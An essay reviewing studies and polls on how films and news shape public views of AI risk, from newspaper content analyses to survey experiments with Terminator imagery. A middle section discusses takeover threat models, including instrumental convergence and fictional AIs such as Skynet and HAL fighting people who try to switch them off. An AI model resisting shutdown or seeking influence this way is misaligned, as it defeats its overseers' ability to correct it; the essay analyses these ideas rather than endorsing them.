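Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, found that news reports differed from the films. They collected every article that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in all, and picked out the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each paragraph, rated its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked any specific hopes or concerns in it.

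Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The newspaper printed far more of both kinds of article in 2015 than in 2005.

The mix of concerns also changed. In the late 1980s, during a slump known as an AI winter, a common complaint was that AI was making too little progress. That complaint later became rarer, while worries about ethics and jobs grew. The share of AI articles mentioning the fear that humans would lose control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s.

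This last trend rests on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, or about eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule for another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed about 40% of the genuine cases. Workers also agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic, though ordinary disagreement would not easily explain a gap of two or three to one.

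Fast and Horvitz used films to explain the fear of losing control, giving "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples. Skynet is the military computer in *The Terminator*, and *Ex Machina* is a 2014 film about a robot that escapes from its maker. But the newspaper passages they quote are about real people. In one from 2009, computer scientists debate whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Another, from 2015, describes the worries of the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Horvitz was a chair of the 2009 scientists' panel, which the newspaper had covered on its front page.

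These passages suggest that reporters wrote about losing control because prominent people were talking about it. The timing does not rule out some influence from films. The newspaper's link between AI and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, well before the later worries, but the share of AI articles that discussed AI in fiction grew over the whole period.

Fast and Horvitz treated the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion. Their one check on this was to train a program to recognise the fear of losing control and run it on comments about AI from the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015. The fear followed a similar trend there. However, Reddit users are not a random sample of the public, and some had presumably read the same news.

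Another study, which Kelley and colleagues mention briefly, also did not support the idea that news coverage of AI is negative. Both results predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The New York Times data end six years before that, so they cannot show whether coverage was still mostly optimistic once millions of readers were using AI themselves.

### A Terminator in every article

People who campaign about AI risk remember the coverage very differently. Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers such as nuclear weapons and AI. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalled that "every article" about the institute's early work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Yudkowsky made the same complaint in a 2018 interview, and said people on all sides were annoyed with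 the journalists responsible.

Both accounts can be true. Javorsky was describing articles about an organisation that warns of disaster, which are a small part of all AI coverage. Fast and Horvitz also analysed only text, so a photograph of a metal skeleton would not have made a cheerful article about medical robots count as pessimistic. But Javorsky was speaking from memory, and "every article" is probably an exaggeration.

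She objected that the picture misleads people, who imagine a powerful AI as something with a "Machiavellian soul" when real systems have no malevolence or human intent. Her institute has responded by sponsoring more hopeful fiction, including a contest for television scripts in which AI serves people fairly, though the winning script included a murder.

### The films' danger and the researchers' danger

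In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Amnon Eden, who runs a think tank on advanced computing, tried to separate the films from the serious arguments. He wrote that the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. An AI could harm people because they are in the way of its goal, much as a builder might destroy an anthill without disliking ants. Eden regarded the spontaneous appearance of hostile machines as a human-centred fantasy. He complained that critics attack film plots and believe they have refuted the researchers, and that some have even attributed those plots to the researchers.

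A powerful AI that was indifferent to humans would be as deadly as a hostile one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that an AI far more capable than humans and with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes this passage when comparing rival visions of AI.

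Films also show the danger as robots with guns, whereas the AI in the researchers' argument is software. It might control weapons, and the campaign against "killer robots" concerns weapons that choose their own targets. But the software could also act through money or persuasion. In one scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, society comes to rely on systems that seek influence for their own ends, and breaks down when those systems fail.

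Finally, humans in films usually have a chance against the machines. The survivors in *The Terminator* fight Skynet for years and win. Many researchers think people would have little hope against a far more intelligent opponent. Others worry about a gradual loss of control without any battles, as in Kaczynski's scenario, where people might never notice a moment when they lost.

| | *The Terminator* | The Borg | The danger researchers argue for |
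|---|---|---|---|
| Where the machines come from | Humans build a military computer | Unexplained, but not built by humans | Humans build AI whose goals differ from their own |
| Why they harm people | Skynet sees people as a threat | They want perfection and other species' knowledge | People are in the way, or could switch the AI off |
| What form they take | Software that commands robots | Bodies of flesh and machinery | Software that may act through machines or people |
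| How the conflict goes | Humans win a long war | Humans repel invasions | Sudden defeat, or a gradual loss of control |

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

The journalist Kelsey Piper was asked on a podcast in 2021 whether the danger in *Terminator 2* was real. She answered that AI risk did not look much like the film. She thought stories about robots that come to hate humanity had damaged work on AI risk, because people who had those stories in mind would find the idea ridiculous.

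skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do good as effectively as possible, replied that the honest answer to the podcast question was yes. The argument has two premises. People may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. The premises make for a plausible film and, according to skluug, for a real danger, and for the same reasons.

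skluug's best evidence is the films' own dialogue. Skynet does not hate anyone. In the first film it decides on extermination because it sees all people as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. AI researchers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence: an AI with almost any goal has reason to prevent people from shutting it down, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills for a similar reason, after the crew discuss disconnecting it.

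Eden called Skynet malevolent and praised *2001* for a subtler and more rational AI, but both computers attack people who might switch them off, which undermines part of his distinction. He also mentioned, with some reservations, the theory that self-preservation may be a basic drive of advanced AI. If that theory is right, Skynet's motive in *The Terminator* is roughly accurate.

The journalist Dylan Matthews had argued in an article that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*. He drew on Christiano's scenarios and took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, and gave control of the military as a central example. In response to skluug's criticism, Matthews admitted that he had not seen the film in a while.

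skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd and that the film does little with the idea of an AI far cleverer than people. The machines fight a roughly fair war, presumably because there would be no film otherwise. In skluug's opinion, this makes the real danger worse than the fictional one, which is an odd reason to reassure an audience that the two are different.

skluug goes too far in arguing that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen, since studios would make such films anyway. The resemblance supports describing the risk accurately, including the parts that sound like a film, but it does not make the two premises any more likely to be true.

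Avoiding the comparison with science fiction may not help much either. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up the world's resources making them. The example involves no robot soldiers or hatred, yet a critic in City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* called it very early science fiction, taken from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a poem of 1797. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster AI development, has also associated its critics with Frankenstein and the Terminator.

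skluug also thinks that denying the resemblance can backfire. Listeners who hear that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, followed by a description of machines exterminating humanity, may suspect that the speaker is hiding something. Piper feared that the same listeners would laugh if the speaker accepted the comparison. They disagree about how an audience would react, and the film's script cannot settle that.

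## What surveys of the public find

In a 2020 American survey, people who watched the most science fiction were more favourable to AI than people who watched none. If films about hostile machines make people afraid of AI, those viewers should have been among the most afraid. By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI might threaten human survival, but those polls provide much more information about how many people are worried than about why.

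### Which fears people know and which they hold

Cave and Dihal's hopes and fears became survey questions in *Scary Robots*. A market research agency put them to 1,078 members of an online panel on behalf of the BBC, and weighted the answers to represent the British population. Respondents read eight short statements in random order. They reported whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, rated their feelings about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated how likely it was to come true. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal counted ratings of 1 to 3 as concern, and likelihood ratings of 8 to 10 as "likely". The results for the four fears were:

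| Fear | What the statement described | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | People rely too much on machines, which replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation | People prefer interacting with AI to interacting with humans | 20% | 51% | 18% |
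| Inhumanity | AI enhances people's bodies until they are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The statement for uprising was about computers becoming more powerful than people, with no mention of rebellion or violence. Someone could think this likely without expecting computers to attack anyone, so the 30% figure does not measure how many Britons expected something like *The Terminator*.

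Inhumanity, the fear that best fits the Borg, was the least familiar of the eight ideas. Only 13% of respondents remembered hearing of it. The Borg had been on television for about thirty years, so most respondents either had not watched them or did not connect them with AI. After reading the statement, 38% found it worrying, but few thought it would happen.

The more familiar a fear was, the more people thought it likely. Concern did not follow the same order. Alienation worried as many people as obsolescence, although far fewer had heard of it. The availability heuristic would explain the link between familiarity and perceived likelihood, but another possible explanation is that people hear most about the things that are most likely to happen. The comparison between alienation and obsolescence is slightly less clear because the obsolescence statement mistakenly mentioned relationships as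 well as jobs.

Slovic's finding about uncontrollable hazards may apply here, since 62% of the respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Their explanations mentioned companies that would go ahead regardless, politicians who never listened, and scientists who knew more than the respondents. Some thought that technology advances whatever anyone does. These explanations are about being powerless against other people or against progress, and have little to do with losing control of machines.

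### How often people mention films

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 (25%) mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator* and two named *Star Trek*. The film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* had the most mentions, six, perhaps only because the question contained its title. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal thought 14 mentions were too few to conclude anything about the influence of fiction. The mentions of robots are ambiguous evidence of that influence, because films usually give AI a body, but real robotics also overlaps with AI. Nearly 8% of respondents expressed anxiety, more than mentioned fiction, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

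Americans mentioned fiction more often when Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named *The Terminator* or Skynet and five who named *Star Trek*. Another 13% described AI as a danger that could get out of hand. The dangers included surveillance and job losses, and 56 people, about 3% of the sample, wrote about AI taking over or ending the world. Another 9% described AI as a means of progress.

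Only about 1% of respondents mentioned both science fiction and a danger. Those who thought first of fiction were no less supportive of AI than other people, after Brewer and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age, education and politics. This suggests that most people who had films in mind were not afraid of AI. However, many respondents typed a single word. Someone who wrote "Skynet" may well have meant that AI would try to kill everyone, but would count only as having mentioned science fiction.

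Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely than others to mention the genre, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as a danger and also more likely to describe it as progress, which fits the mixture of hopes and worries in the newspapers.

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. Respondents could tick every source from which they got information about AI, and 560 of them (46%) ticked entertainment media, almost as many as the 572 who ticked the news. The share of people who connected AI with fiction was much higher here than the 2% in the British survey, partly because this question offered entertainment as a possible answer.

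Respondents who ticked entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. This is probably the most direct test in these surveys of whether people who learn about AI from films are more likely to expect the kind of disaster films show. But it relies on people knowing where their ideas came from, and someone who absorbed a belief from a film long ago may have forgotten the film.

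### People who find the films realistic

Nader and colleagues did find a connection when they asked a different question: whether entertainment media represent AI realistically. They compared the people who agreed with those who disagreed. The percentages below follow from the counts in their results:

| Belief | Find the portrayals realistic | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% (108 of 455) | 19% (33 of 175) |
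| They could have affection for an AI | 42% (153 of 361) | 15% (23 of 149) |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% (247 of 455) | 69% (120 of 175) |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% (207 of 455) | 59% (104 of 175) |
| Optimistic about AI, among those who took a side | 83% (300 of 362) | 64% (77 of 121) |

Nader and colleagues reported that people who found the portrayals realistic were 1.3 times more likely to believe in a takeover. This is a ratio of odds, which compares the people who held the belief with those who did not:

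(108 ÷ 347) ÷ (33 ÷ 142) ≈ 1.3.

The difference is only five percentage points and may be due to chance. Nader and colleagues gave a probability of 0.005 that chance alone would produce a difference this large, but a standard test on these four counts gives about 0.19. Their test may have included people who neither agreed nor disagreed, which would change the result. The difference for emotional relationships is much larger and does not have this problem.

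Even a solid link would not show that films had persuaded anyone. A person who already expects machines to take over, perhaps after reading an article about it, will naturally find a film about a takeover more realistic. This group was also the more optimistic of the two, so it would be odd to call it frightened. Its members seem readier to believe in powerful AI of any kind, whether as a lover or a conqueror, which is roughly what Kirby's idea of the diegetic prototype predicts.

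People who thought the films realistic were less likely to expect duller dangers involving jobs and surveillance, which resembles Bostrom's good-story bias. Nader and colleagues offered the similar explanation that films cover destructive robots and love stories, while the news covers the economy and privacy.

In the survey by Nader and colleagues, many people associated AI with killer robots but did not believe it could take over the world. Killer robots were an image that came to mind for 527 people when they thought of AI, but when all respondents were asked what AI can do, only 228 (19%) ticked taking over the world. By comparison, 624 ticked replacing human jobs.

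Respondents also judged films and series individually. *Black Mirror*, a series of mostly dark stories about technology, ranked highest for realism: 57% thought it realistic, compared with 37% for *Star Trek* and 35% for the *Terminator* films. While 35% said the *Terminator* films portrayed AI negatively, 16% said they portrayed it positively. For *Star Trek*, 31% called the portrayal positive, 7% called it negative and half called it mixed.

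### Science fiction viewers like AI more

In a March 2020 survey by Brewer and colleagues, 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more to be done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it (University of Delaware, *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views*, 2020). Frequent viewers were also more likely to say that AI would do society more good than harm. Of the survey results, these fit least well with the idea that robot films make people afraid. Brewer found them fascinating because science fiction films so often portray AI negatively.

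Later surveys found similar patterns for other technologies. For *Artists or art thieves?* (2024), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues asked 1,035 Americans in December 2022 about programs that generate images. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to believe that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. People can therefore support a technology while expecting it to do harm, so a survey that measures only support may miss their fears.

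In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two hypothetical technologies, copying human minds into computers and making other planets habitable. Science fiction viewers were more supportive of both. Their greater support for copying minds is striking because some of its best-known portrayals are horrifying. In *Black Mirror*, for example, people enslave copied minds or repeatedly electrocute them. Viewers who felt immersed in science fiction were more likely to think that people would develop both technologies, as transportation theory predicts. Interest in science news predicted support even more strongly than watching science fiction did.

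In the British survey, 48% of men and 39% of women had heard of the story of machines becoming more powerful than people, and better-off people were more familiar with it than poorer people. In Brewer and colleagues' American survey, men and people with higher incomes were more supportive of AI. If these patterns hold in both countries, the groups that know the story best are not the ones that most oppose AI.

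### Enthusiasts choose the genre

None of this shows that science fiction makes people like AI. People choose what they watch, and someone who enjoys gadgets is more likely both to watch films about robots and to want AI. Researchers call this a selection problem, because the people who watch these films already differed from those who don't.

A simple calculation shows how selection alone could produce the American figures. Suppose that 75% of people who like technology want more AI development, that 45% of everyone else does, and that films have no effect at all. Suppose also that 73% of frequent science fiction viewers like technology, but only 33% of non-viewers do. Then support would be

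frequent viewers: 0.73 × 75% + 0.27 × 45% ≈ 67%

non-viewers: 0.33 × 75% + 0.67 × 45% ≈ 55%.

The films could even be frightening people. If 90% of frequent viewers liked technology, 72% of the whole group would want more AI development before seeing any films. If the films then lowered support by five points, it would still be 67%. These assumptions are invented, but they show that the 12-point gap could appear whether the films reassure people, alarm them or have no effect.

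People who already fear AI might avoid films about it, or seek them out because the subject fascinates them. Finding that viewers were more afraid would therefore not by itself show that the films caused their fear.

Brewer and colleagues tried to account for selection in two ways. They first compared people who were alike in other respects, including age, sex, education, income, politics, religious attendance, trust in scientific authority and reliance on technology. In this comparison, the most frequent science fiction viewers scored only about 0.12 points higher than the least frequent on a 0-to-4 scale of support for AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the gap in the raw figures apparently came from other differences between frequent and infrequent viewers.

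They surveyed 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020 and measured how their support had changed. Measuring the change helps because whatever already made a person like or dislike AI should mostly show up in their March answer. Frequent viewing predicted a change of about 0.06 points, well within the margin of error. Following technology news did predict a change, with its most frequent followers moving about 0.3 points further towards supporting AI than people who seldom followed it.

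This is better evidence than a single survey, but it does not rule out an influence from fiction. Six months is a short time, and the adults in the sample had been watching films for decades. If *The Terminator* had frightened someone in 1984, the fear would already have lowered their support by March 2020, and there would have been no change to measure afterwards. Cultivation theory is about slow effects like this. The effects of friendly and hostile machines may also have cancelled out, and this would not show in the data because the survey did not record which films people had watched.

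Science fiction may affect viewers differently depending on whether they follow technology news and talk about technology. Among people who regularly followed technology news, frequent science fiction viewers were later more supportive of AI than non-viewers, at 2.89 against 2.30. Among frequent viewers, those who regularly talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues scored 1.77, against 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggested that the news led viewers to see friendly machines as plausible and menacing ones as far-fetched, while menacing machines gave people more to talk about. This explanation is a guess, because they did not record the conversations. Together, the combinations of news, films and conversation explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later support for AI.

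### A question that starts with killer robots

The wording of a survey question can remind people of films just before they answer. In 2017 the IT company SQS polled 2,000 Britons aged 18 to 65. According to IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?*, SQS began the question by telling them that films and television series portray "intelligent robots who malfunction and kill humans", then asked how far away they felt the technology in the films was. 45% answered "likely" and 17% "very likely", and the headline reported that 62% of Britons believed killer robots would become reality.

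The question gave respondents a vivid example, which by the availability heuristic should make the danger seem more likely. It also asked how far away the technology was, which assumes that it will arrive, and "likely" does not answer that question. Some respondents may have meant that robots will kill people, and others only that intelligent robots like those in films will exist. The figure rose to 72% among people who understood AI and were interested in it, which would make sense if many of them were thinking about the technology rather than the killing.

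SQS blamed the public's negativity on productions such as *Westworld* and *I, Robot*, but its own question had reminded everyone of them. The answers therefore cannot show how often people think of killer robots unprompted. In *Scary Robots*, only 30% thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than people, which is a much milder statement. The two figures are not directly comparable, because *Scary Robots* counted only the top three points on a ten-point scale, but the difference is large enough to make the headline hard to trust.

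Other polls share this problem to a lesser degree. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review focused on North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters phrase their questions, whom they ask and when. They also found few good studies that track opinion over time. It is therefore risky to measure the growth of fear by comparing figures from different polls.

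### Public concern in 2025 and 2026

Recent polls have found worries about both everyday uses of AI and the end of humanity. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, asked people in Britain about eight uses of AI. They scored each use from −3 to +3 by subtracting a person's concern about it from the benefit that person saw in it. Driverless cars and mental health chatbots scored lowest. Driverless cars scored −0.7 among people on both the left and the right, while AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan scored 1.3 and 1.4 in the two groups. Robotic care assistants scored close to zero. If film robots determined how people felt about AI, one might expect these assistants to score lower than driverless cars.

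In the United States, three polls within about a month asked whether AI might destroy humanity:

- The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day and probably describes the same poll, which Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, attributes to Politico.
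- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.
- In October, only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which describes a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the research company Ipsos.

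Opinion almost certainly did not fall from 73% to 33% in a few weeks. People can be concerned about a danger they think unlikely, just as they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The 33% is the best measure of how many Americans think extinction is a serious prospect, and the 73% is the best measure of how many find the possibility troubling. Even 33% is a large share of the country. The word "terrified" in Landymore's headline doesn't describe either group very well, though it may describe some of the 38% who were very concerned.

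Extinction was still the least common fear in the October poll. Respondents rated five dangers, and the shares who saw a high risk were:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- the loss of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- greater economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

Losing the ability to decide is the danger closest to a loss of control, and it resembles Kaczynski's scenario of gradual dependence. Nearly twice as many Americans saw a high risk of this as of extinction, although no famous film is about it. This counts against the idea that people's fears simply follow the most dramatic stories. But respondents may have been thinking of students who ask a chatbot to do their homework, not of the collapse of civilisation.

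Commenting on the Quinnipiac results, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. The Borg and Skynet are poor models for that fear because they threaten people without a human villain directing them. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were hopeful about its scientific uses but concerned about jobs.

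Opinion has probably become more negative since 2020. That year, 49% of Nader and colleagues' respondents were optimistic about the future of AI and 20% were pessimistic. In the October 2026 poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results can't be used to calculate the size of the change. The age pattern also seems to have reversed. Younger respondents were more optimistic than older ones in 2020, but in 2026 the under-30s were the most negative age group, with 65% calling AI bad for society.

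The famous robot films are a weak explanation for such a change, because they were just as famous in 2020. The September and October polls followed public warnings from the leaders of AI companies, and both The Express Tribune and Landymore connected the public's fears with those warnings. A poll taken after a warning cannot establish that the warning caused the fear, and people's experience of AI and worries about work had also changed. Films may still have contributed by giving people a ready picture of what the executives were talking about. To find out, pollsters would have needed to survey the same people before and after the warnings, asking about their fears, the films they had watched and the warnings they had heard.

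## What experiments with fictional machines find

Reminding people of killer robots, or showing them a picture of the Terminator, seems to do little on average to change their opinion of real machines. Alarming news articles and gentle stories about robots have had clearer effects. These findings come mostly from experiments, which avoid the selection problem that makes surveys of science fiction viewers hard to interpret.

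### What random assignment adds

In an experiment, chance decides who sees a film. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 people like technology, and an experimenter picks 500 of the 1,000 at random to watch a film about robots. Each group will include about 250 people who like technology, and rarely fewer than 230 or more than 270. Random selection also roughly balances age, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the film caused the difference.

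This only works for things the experimenter assigned. Researchers often also ask participants which films they have already seen, and a comparison based on those answers is still a survey comparison, even if it appears in the same article as an experiment.

Experimenters can also miss small effects. With 500 people in each group and opinion about evenly split, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to six percentage points. An experimenter who finds "no effect" with groups this size can rule out a large effect, but not one of three or four points.

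### The words "killer robots"

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and Gregory McNeal, a writer for Forbes, accused the campaigners of using scare tactics. The political scientist Charli Carpenter thought the accusation made sense only if the name frightened people. She tested this on 1,000 Americans in 2013 and described the test on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered a question about "autonomous weapons", and the other half answered the same question about "killer robots". In another question, she compared dry military language with the phrase "lethal robots".

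The wording made almost no difference. A majority opposed the weapons with either wording, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. One reader of the blog suggested that a comic-book name might make people take the issue less seriously, which is Joy's second explanation. Carpenter replied that she had considered both possibilities and found little sign of either. But the effects could have cancelled out if the name frightened some people and amused others.

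In 2018 Carpenter and Kevin Young described a further experiment on the political science website Good Authority. They again varied the name of the weapons, using a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They also asked people which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half were asked this before giving their opinion on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If films affect opinion by coming easily to mind, people who had just been thinking about them should have been more opposed to the weapons. Neither the name nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

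Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This result is correlational because it relies on people's past viewing, which the experiment did not assign. A person can want more AI and still not want it to choose whom to kill, so the result need not conflict with Brewer and colleagues' finding that frequent viewers were more favourable to AI.

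The most devoted science fiction viewers were even more opposed if the film questions came first. The order of the questions was random, so being reminded of the films may really have affected these people. But the result cannot show that watching the films had made them more sensitive to the reminder, because people were not randomly assigned to become devoted viewers. The result also comes from a small part of the sample, and researchers who look at enough small groups will eventually find an effect in one by chance.

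Young and Carpenter concluded that fiction about killer robots has no significant effect on the general population. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it tested the effect of reminding people of films they had already seen, and those films could have influenced them years earlier. The reasons people gave in their own words support the conclusion better, because only a few mentioned science fiction.

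### Carpenter's dispute with Horowitz

Carpenter's first survey also led to an argument about what such questions measure. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on the weapons, had appealed to the Martens clause, a passage in the laws of war that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". Carpenter's finding that most Americans opposed the weapons seemed to support this appeal.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, then asked a version of her question. Among people who received no further information, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Support was higher among people who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

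In a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that leading questions can get people to say almost anything. Horowitz had described possible advantages of the weapons as facts and left out the dangers, such as civilian deaths. If she had described weapons that went haywire and turned on their masters, she wrote, he would have been the first to complain. She also argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, but he had measured how far they would set it aside for a military advantage. She preferred to ask a neutral question and let people explain their answers.

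Horowitz replied that he wanted to know whether opinion depends on context, and had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. He was interested in context because most people know little about autonomous weapons and will hear about them from politicians and campaigners. He had told some participants that the weapons were no more effective than others. He had not described them as worse, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them. He also pointed out that neutral questions have a weakness, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones whatever they think about autonomy.

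Carpenter's method is better for finding out what people already think, and her objection to the one-sided scenarios is fair. But only an experiment like Horowitz's can show what would change people's minds. His result also helps explain hers. A frightening name had not changed people's opinions of these weapons, but a claim about soldiers' lives did, which suggests that those opinions were not too firm to change. The comparison is rough because Horowitz's convenience sample did not represent the country.

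Opposition to the weapons extends well beyond the United States. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61% of people in a 26-country poll opposed them and 22% supported them. The campaign commissioned the poll, so Carpenter's warning about question wording applies too.

### Pictures of Skynet

A name may be too weak a reminder of a film. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used pictures instead in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Their experiment was part of the March 2020 survey of 1,936 Americans that also supplied Brewer and colleagues' figures on science fiction viewers.

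The experiment was about framing, which means presenting an issue so that some of its features stand out more than others. All participants read a short definition of AI, and one group read nothing else. A second group also read a "social progress" statement that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A third group instead read a "Pandora's box" statement that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A fourth group read both statements.

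Bingaman and colleagues separately assigned participants at random to see no pictures, two virtual assistants (Siri and Amazon's Echo Dot), two real personal robots, or menacing AIs from films. The film pictures showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Participants then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 was the most favourable to AI.

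The average support score was 2.59 for people who read only the social progress statement, 2.55 for those who read both statements, 2.50 for those who read neither and 2.41 for those who read only the Pandora's box statement. Only the 0.18-point gap between the social progress and Pandora's box groups was larger than chance would readily explain. The Pandora's box statement, which said AI could end humanity, did not reliably lower support compared with reading neither statement.

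The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, but their effect depended on the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when people read about social progress and saw the virtual assistants. It was lowest, at 2.22, when they read about Pandora's box and saw Skynet and Ultron. Bingaman and colleagues suggested that people were unsure what a picture implied until they read the text. If so, the Terminator pictures that Javorsky remembered in newspaper articles would affect readers most when the article was already alarming.

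The difference of half a point probably exaggerates the effect. There were 16 combinations of text and picture, with about 120 people in each. Individual scores typically varied by about 0.9 points around the average, so the uncertainty in each group's average was roughly

0.9 ÷ √120 ≈ 0.08.

The highest and lowest of 16 such averages would usually be about 0.3 points apart even if the words and pictures had no effect. The combined effect was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but it explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

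Bingaman and colleagues noted that one sentence and a few still images are a modest test, and that they measured only the immediate effect in one country. They measured support for AI, not fear of it. A participant could have looked at a picture of the Terminator, decided that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, and still wanted to fund research on it.

### What a whole story can change

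According to transportation theory, fiction persuades mainly by absorbing people in a story, which pictures and labels cannot do. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on how dystopian narratives affect political attitudes. The stories consistently made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found no evidence for the common belief that such stories reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they can influence it.

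So fiction changed people's opinions here, but someone looking only for increased pessimism would have missed the change. It may have taught them something about when rebellion is right. Robot stories could have a similar effect. In *Terminator 2*, the heroes destroy a company's laboratory to prevent Skynet from existing, and some viewers might become more willing to excuse sabotage without becoming more afraid of computers. This is a guess, because Jones and Paris studied attitudes to political action, not technology.

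An outlandish setting may weaken a story's influence. Green and Brock could not test this because their stories had everyday settings. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which David Rapp and others put information into more or less fantastic story worlds. People later used information from the fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from ordinary ones. This supports a weak version of discounting, in which people give less weight to science fiction but do not ignore it.

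### Friendly robots

In *Tell Me Your Story, Robot*, Mara, Appel and colleagues (2013) recruited 75 visitors at a technology museum in Austria to meet Telenoid, a puppet-sized robot that looks humanlike and transmits a distant person's voice and movements. They randomly assigned visitors to first read a one-page science fiction story about Telenoid, an information leaflet about it, or nothing. Each visitor then sat on a sofa with the robot on their lap and talked to it for five minutes. The museum employee who operated the robot did not know what the visitor had read.

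Visitors rated how useful the robot was and how willing they would be to have one at home, both on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What visitors read first | Usefulness | Willingness to have one |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction story | 5.24 | 3.95 |
| Information leaflet | 4.50 | 2.74 |
| Nothing | 3.92 | 2.94 |

The story and the leaflet covered the same points about the robot's appearance, functions and purpose, so the difference in readers' responses probably came from the story form. Even so, people who read the story rated the idea of having a Telenoid only at about the middle of the scale.

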